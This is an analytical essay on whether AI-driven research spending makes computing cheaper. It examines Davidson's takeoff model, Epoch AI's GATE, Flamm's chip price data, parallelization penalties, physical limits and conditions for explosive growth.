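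Up to 2025, the AI chip boom looks like an ordinary upswing. Sales rose, and companies spent about the usual share of sales on research. In the kind of wake-up Davidson describes, investors and governments would fund research because of what they expected AI to become, so research spending should start to grow faster than sales. At Nvidia and TSMC, it grew more slowly than sales, and Nvidia gave its shareholders money that it could have spent on engineers.

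The case that people are recognising AI's potential is stronger if we look at spending on computing instead. Customers are buying AI chips fast enough to double Nvidia's sales in a year, and investors are preparing to finance hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure. Some of that demand surely reflects expectations about future AI. Those expectations may therefore have indirectly caused part of the rise in research spending, even though the money reaches chip companies as ordinary revenue.

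Research growth of 25 percent or more across the eleven companies in 2026 would be faster than sales alone had produced in the previous decade, but sales have never grown this quickly in that time either. This makes it harder to tell whether research spending is following sales or the incentive to do research has changed. If memory prices fell and research growth dropped back to 5 percent, research was following sales. If companies kept increasing research by close to 17 percent a year while sales were flat, the incentive would have changed.

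## How research spending turns into cheaper computing

Davidson estimates that computation per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative research spending doubles. A surge in annual budgets would therefore make computing much cheaper, but slowly, because cumulative spending already includes decades of earlier budgets. If annual spending began growing at 17 percent instead of 5 percent, computation per dollar would be only about 19 percent higher after three years than without the surge, and seven times higher after ten. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses nearly the same equation with different numbers, and the gain after ten years is only about a fifth.

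### The semi-endogenous growth model

Davidson uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In this kind of model, technology improves because people do research on it, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress stays steady only if the research effort keeps growing. If *A* is computation per dollar and *K* is cumulative spending, then:

*A* = constant × *K*^*r*

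In continuous growth rates, this becomes:

*growth of computation per dollar = r × growth of cumulative spending*

At an *r* of 5.2, cumulative spending that grows by 6 percent a year makes computation per dollar grow by about 31 percent a year.

Progress still gets harder even with such a high *r*. Each doubling of computation per dollar takes about 14 percent more research than the one before (2^(1/5.2) = 1.14), so the cost of a doubling doubles after about five doublings. If the industry froze its real budget today, cumulative spending would grow by a smaller percentage each year, so growth in computation per dollar would fall from 31 percent a year to about 20 percent after ten years.

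### How Davidson estimated the returns

For each period, Davidson divided the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these results:

| Period | Growth of computation per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending | Returns to research, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Both periods together | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
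| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses the last row as his central estimate because most AI work runs on GPUs (graphics processors). He thinks the true value could be higher if returns recover towards their long-run average, or lower if they have kept falling since 2018.

The table is based on limited data. Davidson read computation per dollar for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an earlier forecast of AI progress, so the first three rows rest on three data points. The GPU row uses a larger set of prices, but its spending figures after 2015 are his extrapolation. Small errors in spending growth also change *r* a lot. For GPUs, *r* would be 6.4 if cumulative spending grew by 4.4 percent a year instead of 5.4 percent, and 4.4 if it grew by 6.4 percent.

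The method also attributes every improvement in computation per dollar to research, although larger factories and production experience lower costs too. If they accounted for a quarter of the improvement in GPUs, the return to research alone would be 3.9.

### How much of the slowdown came from slower spending

Growth in computation per dollar fell from 61 percent a year before 2008 to 23 percent afterwards, a drop of 38 percentage points. If the returns to research spending, *r*, had stayed at their earlier level, the slower growth of cumulative spending would have reduced growth in computation per dollar to about 39 percent a year. By this estimate, slower spending growth explains 22 points of the drop and lower returns explain the other 16.

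The split changes if we do the steps in the other order. Lowering *r* first makes returns responsible for 25 points and spending for 13. Logarithms avoid the problem:

ln(61 ÷ 23) = ln(8.5 ÷ 5.4) + ln(7.2 ÷ 4.3)

0.98 ≈ 0.45 + 0.52

Slower spending therefore explains a little under half of the slowdown. Using the GPU row as the end point raises that share to almost 60 percent, but that compares computers in general with one type of chip.

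More research money could reverse the part of the slowdown that came from slower spending growth. It could reverse the part that came from lower returns only if the fall in returns was temporary or engineers found a new technology that was easier to improve.

### What chip prices show

Other evidence points to a much sharper slowdown. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2018) analyzed two decades of Intel's list prices, adjusting for features such as processor speed and on-chip memory. He found that adjusted prices for desktop processors fell by about 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, but by only 3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

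Prices of other chips also began to fall more slowly. Memory prices fell by 27 to 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, depending on the index. Over the next five years, the change ranged from a fall of 14 percent a year to a rise of 2 percent. In a study of contract manufacturing that Flamm cites, the quality-adjusted price of finished wafers fell by 16 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2010.

The Intel figure for 2010 to 2014 implies an *r* of only about 0.5, since 3 percent is roughly half of the growth in cumulative spending. This may understate *r*, because a price includes the seller's profit as well as its costs. Intel dominated its market, and Flamm suggests that it may no longer have been passing on all of its cost savings.

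Intel's figures for its transistor costs are hard to use because they conflict. In 2012 it showed investors a chart in which the cost of making a transistor fell by about 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and about 18 percent a year after 2007. In 2015 it presented a different history, in which the cost fell by 12 to 18 percent a year up to 2012 and faster after that. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the actual area of transistors on its chips to a theoretical one. In both versions, costs fell much faster than desktop processor prices did after 2010, so chip research was probably still more productive than those prices suggest.

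The same problem could arise in an AI boom. Davidson ignores the possibility that strong demand would raise chip prices, so his "computation per dollar" is closer to computation per chip. Research could double a chip's performance while buyers got little more computation for their money, at least until production caught up with demand.

Measures of speed, which exclude price, also show a large slowdown. According to Flamm, Intel's desktop processors improved by about 60 percent a year on standard tests in the late 1990s and by 17 to 25 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* uses figures from a textbook, which show performance growth falling from 52 percent a year before 2003 to 23 percent, and then to 9 percent after 2011. The post estimates that the real research spending needed to double processor performance rose by about 18 percent a year.

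If *r* stays constant in Davidson's model, the cost of a doubling rises only as fast as cumulative spending, or 5 to 9 percent a year. An 18 percent rise would mean that *r* was falling by roughly a tenth a year. That is probably too pessimistic for AI, because these tests mostly measure how well a general-purpose processor runs ordinary software. GPUs gain from doing many calculations at once, and AI work is easy to split into calculations that can run that way.

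According to the blog post, research spending slowed around 2000, shortly before processor performance did. That order fits Davidson's model, but performance slowed more sharply than the model implies. If cumulative spending was growing by 9 percent a year in 2000 and growth in annual spending dropped from 10 to 4 percent, cumulative spending would still have been growing by about 7.6 percent a year four years later. That would slow progress by about a sixth, whereas growth in processor performance roughly halved. Heat explains the break better. Around 2004, chips became too hot to run at ever higher speeds, so designers had to add more processor cores instead.

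### Recent figures for AI chips

The 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model assumed that AI hardware improves by 30 to 47 percent a year, expressed as a continuous rate. If cumulative industry spending was growing by about 6 percent a year, *r* would be between 5 and 8. Returns would be at least as good as Davidson's central estimate, with no sign of the decline in Flamm's data.

But the industry's total research spending may be the wrong measure for AI chips. Nvidia's cumulative research spending grew by about 28 percent (continuously compounded) in the year to January 2026. Dividing the same rate of hardware improvement by that growth rate gives an *r* of 1.1 to 1.7. This is too low, because Nvidia's chips also benefit from research at TSMC, ASML and other suppliers. Still, the industry-wide estimate is probably too high for a surge in spending that goes mostly into designing AI chips, since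 that research has already been growing very quickly.

Some of the improvement may also come from less precise arithmetic. *GATE* assumes that an operation on 16-bit numbers takes 16 times as much energy as one on 4-bit numbers. Switching to shorter numbers can therefore greatly raise the operation count, which helps AI developers as long as their systems still work well. But numbers can't be shortened indefinitely, so this gain can't continue for long.

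### Why a surge takes so long to work

Let *h* be the growth rate of cumulative spending, which is annual spending divided by the total so far. When annual spending grows at rate *g*, the top of that fraction grows at *g* and the bottom grows at *h*. The fraction itself therefore grows at *g* − *h*, which gives:

*dh/dt* = *h*(*g* − *h*)

Starting from *h*₀, the solution is:

*h*(*t*) = *g* ÷ [1 + (*g*/*h*₀ − 1) × *e*^(−*gt*)]

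The table starts with *h* at 6 percent, raises *g* to 17 percent at once, and keeps *r* at 5.2.

| Years after the surge starts | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 31% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 9.5% | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 12.7% | 66% | 1.0 year |
| 20 | 16.0% | 83% | 10 months |
| Eventually | 17.0% | 88% | 9 months |

Progress takes about eight years to get halfway from the old pace to the new one. The nine-month doubling time that Davidson gives for a surge is therefore a limit that progress would approach over the decades after wake-up.

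Davidson says in one place that cumulative spending is growing at about 6 percent and in another at about 4 percent, though the 4 percent may be a slip for the growth of annual spending. If the starting rate were 4 percent, growth in computation per dollar after ten years would be about 55 percent instead of 66 percent. The 31 percent in the first row is also somewhat higher than the recent growth he reports, which is about 25 percent.

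The speed of the surge in research spending matters more. If spending grew by 8 percent a year, the low end of Davidson's range, computation per dollar would be growing by 34 percent a year after five years. At 35 percent, the high end, it would be growing by 99 percent a year.

Better designs also take time to reach customers. The Full Takeoff Model adds an average delay of about a year, because some improvements work in existing factories and others need new ones. After that, manufacturers still need time to make enough of the new chips to replace a large part of the world's stock.

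### What a one-time jump would change

If annual spending doubled overnight at wake-up and then grew at 17 percent a year, the growth rate of cumulative spending would double at once, from 6 to 12 percent, because the cumulative total would not yet have changed. Computation per dollar would then grow by 62 percent a year instead of 31. That growth rate would reach 75 percent after five years and 82 percent after ten.

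The jump puts annual spending only about four years ahead, but it puts the growth of computation per dollar almost nine years ahead. This is because an industry that reached the same budget gradually would also have accumulated more total research spending, and the larger that total, the less each extra dollar adds in percentage terms.

The next table shows the factor by which computation per dollar would increase in each case. Without a surge, annual spending keeps growing at 5 percent.

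| Years | No surge | 17% growth | Doubling, then 17% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 138 | 1,650 |

This is why Davidson worries that his model, which has no such jump, is too cautious. Over the three years of his median takeoff, faster growth would barely raise the gain in computation per dollar, but a jump would nearly triple it.

The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that new spending is immediately as productive as existing spending. New teams would need time to learn, and some of the money would go to higher pay. The ten-year figures also assume a constant *r*, which becomes less plausible the further computing improves.

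### Losses from parallel work

Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress in a year, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it by raising each year's spending to a power λ below 1 before adding it to the running total of research. If λ is 0.7, doubling the annual budget increases that year's effective research by only 62 percent (2^0.7 = 1.62).

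The penalty changes the earlier equation to:

*dh/dt* = *h*(λ*g* − *h*)

Here *h* is the growth rate of cumulative effective research. The penalty applies to past research too, so it takes a higher *r* to explain the same past fall in the cost of computing. With λ at 0.7, *r* rises from 5.2 to roughly 7.4. In the long run the higher *r* offsets the penalty, and computation per dollar still approaches growth of 88 percent a year. But getting there takes 1/0.7 times as long, so progress that took ten years without the penalty takes a little over fourteen.

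| Years | 17% growth, no penalty | 17% growth, λ = 0.7 | Doubling first, no penalty | Doubling first, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 44% | 75% | 63% |
| 10 | 66% | 57% | 82% | 72% |
| 20 | 83% | 76% | 87% | 83% |

A one-time jump in research spending loses some of its immediate effect but still speeds up progress a great deal. Even with this penalty, the industry that doubles its budget initially progresses faster than the other industry does after five years.

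*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* objects that the Full Takeoff Model's term "parallelization penalty" suggests a narrower effect than the mathematics does. The model applies the penalty to the combined output of people, equipment and AI systems, so it would understate the contribution of AI systems if they could coordinate better than people or avoid repeating each other's experiments.

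### Why *GATE* responds so weakly

Epoch AI's *GATE* starts from research spending of $100 billion a year. To get this number, Epoch AI took Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that the second-largest company spent half as much, the third a third as much, and so on for 100 companies. This gave about $90 billion, which it rounded up. The method is crude, but the result is close to other estimates for the industry.

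The important difference between the models is how strongly progress responds to extra spending. In the research equation of *GATE*, the exponent on annual spending, λ, is 0.14 for chips, and φ, which determines how quickly progress gets harder, is 0.0769. Davidson's model has the same form with λ set to 1 and φ set to 1/5.2, or about 0.19. The equation has no term for cumulative spending, but the current level of computation per dollar can stand in for it because it reflects all past research.

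In Davidson's model without a parallel penalty, doubling annual spending immediately doubles the growth rate of computation per dollar. With a parallel penalty of λ = 0.14, doubling spending raises the growth rate by only 10 percent, from 27.5 percent a year to about 30 percent. A tenfold increase in spending would raise it to 38 percent.

Epoch AI got 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first, 0.4, estimates how progress responds to additional researchers. It is based on Stockfish, a chess program, which had by far the best data. The second, 0.35, converts spending into researchers, so a 1 percent larger budget buys only 0.35 percent more research labour. That implies nearly two thirds of any extra money goes into higher pay or otherwise fails to buy more labour, about twice the share in Goolsbee's estimates of how federal research spending affects pay.

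Neither number comes from chip research. Improving a chess program is a small software project, where extra programmers may soon get in each other's way. A chip company can assign new people to different products, materials or machines, so its losses from parallel work may be smaller. But experiments on production lines create delays that programmers don't face.

Epoch AI also seems to have adjusted for pay twice. It set φ by dividing 0.4 by Davidson's estimate of 5.2, which treats 5.2 as the return to research labour, but Davidson had already measured the return to real spending. As a result, the long-run return to spending in *GATE* is 0.14 ÷ 0.0769, or 1.8. Setting φ to 0.027 would restore it to 5.2.

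But correcting φ would make little difference for the first ten years of a surge. After ten years of 17 percent growth in spending, computation per dollar would be growing about 32 percent a year, compared with 28 percent in the published version, if we ignore physical limits. The low λ lengthens the lag so much that a change that takes ten years in Davidson's model would take about seventy.

When physical limits are included, growth in computation per dollar slows in *GATE* even during a surge in research spending. If spending grew by 17 percent a year from the start, growth in computation per dollar would fall from 27.5 percent a year to about 23 percent after ten years, for a total rise of about 12-fold. If spending grew by 5 percent a year, growth in computation per dollar would fall to about 20 percent, for a total rise of about 10-fold.

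Historical data provide little evidence about which λ is right. When spending grows steadily, a model in which progress responds strongly to spending but difficulty rises steeply can predict nearly the same progress as one with a weak response and slowly rising difficulty. Only a large, sudden change in spending would clearly distinguish them. The present boom might be such a change if research spending outside Nvidia and Samsung also sped up.

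Epoch AI says that *GATE*'s results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The reviewer in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* found the model's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely, and couldn't tell which assumptions were responsible. One may be that hardware responds weakly to research spending. He also objected to how the model treats AI that is better or faster than people at research, which could have a larger effect.

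### How close the physical limits are

Davidson assumes that *r* falls towards zero as computing approaches the limits of physics, but his worked example of a nine-month doubling time leaves this out. *GATE* gives a way to include this decline. The model starts with hardware that performs about 10^18 operations a year for each dollar of its price, roughly the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, and sets the maximum at 10^23. The growth in performance per dollar from a given research effort is proportional to the number of tenfold improvements left. After computing has become ten times cheaper, four of the original five remain, so the same effort produces 80 percent as much growth.

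Applying this rule to Davidson's model lowers his forecast considerably. With 17 percent growth in spending, growth in computation per dollar would peak at about 44 percent a year after eight years, well short of 88 percent, and fall back to 28 percent after twenty. Over ten years, computation per dollar would increase 55-fold instead of 138-fold. Without a surge in spending, it would increase 14-fold, so the surge would still make computing about four times cheaper. Much of the benefit would come in the first decade.

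The maximum is very uncertain, and Epoch AI considers values a hundred times higher or lower. It may also be too high because the calculation is inconsistent. Epoch AI estimates a limit on energy efficiency for 4-bit arithmetic and converts it to 16-bit arithmetic, the precision it uses for the H100, but then calculates the maximum from the 4-bit figure. Using the 16-bit figure would lower the maximum to about 10^22, leaving four tenfold improvements instead of five. The ten-year gain from the surge would then be about 45-fold.

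Practical obstacles could slow progress well before these limits. Flamm writes that heat already prevents many chips from running all their cores at full speed, and he cites a projection that up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay switched off by 2018. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose from under $30 million in 2004 to about $270 million in 2014. Nvidia and AMD skipped one generation of manufacturing technology and waited five years before moving to a new one.

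Yet the GPU data in Davidson's estimate include those five years, and computation per dollar still grew an average of 28 percent a year. Designers found other ways to improve the chips. Davidson didn't study the limits of current technology in detail, and he notes progress could be slower or faster if the industry moved to a different kind of computing.

### Estimates of the returns from 2025 and 2026

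Davidson has continued to use a similar value for *r*. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), estimates the return to hardware research at 5, compared with about 0.8 to 1.3 for software and 0.32 for technology across the whole economy.

The slides attribute the 5 to the work of Bloom and his co-authors, so it doesn't independently confirm Davidson's 5.2. It matches their data on Moore's law, in which transistor counts grew 35 percent a year and effective researchers grew 6.8 percent, a ratio of 5.1. That ratio uses transistor counts instead of computation per dollar, and researchers instead of real spending. The two estimates also cover different periods, so their close agreement is partly luck.

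*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar method, dividing growth in the efficiency of AI software by growth in research effort. This works on a balanced growth path, where everything has grown at steady rates for a long time and annual and cumulative research grow equally fast. The chip industry isn't on such a path, because its annual spending has been growing more slowly than its cumulative spending. Dividing the 28 percent growth for GPUs by the 4 percent growth in annual spending would give an *r* of 7, which is too high.

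*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates growth in research effort separately for people, computing for experiments and AI systems that do research, and weights each by its share of spending. A similar breakdown would be useful for chips because Nvidia now spends heavily on computing for its researchers. It could show how much of the recent growth in the company's research budget went to additional engineers.

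The value of *r* for chips has a large effect on the question in the slides. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for growth that keeps accelerating:

0.5*f*_A + *f*_Y + *f*_S + 5*f*_h > 1

Each *f* is the share of work that AI has taken over: *f*_A in general research, *f*_Y in ordinary production, *f*_S in software research and *f*_h in chip research. Because *f*_h is multiplied by 5, automating just over a fifth of chip research would be enough on its own.

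The working paper that followed, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. If we put the same shares into the condition from the slides and use the lowest software estimate, 0.825, the total is 1.15, comfortably above the threshold. Replacing the return of 5 in that condition with the long-run return of 1.8 from *GATE* lowers the total to 0.99, just below the threshold.
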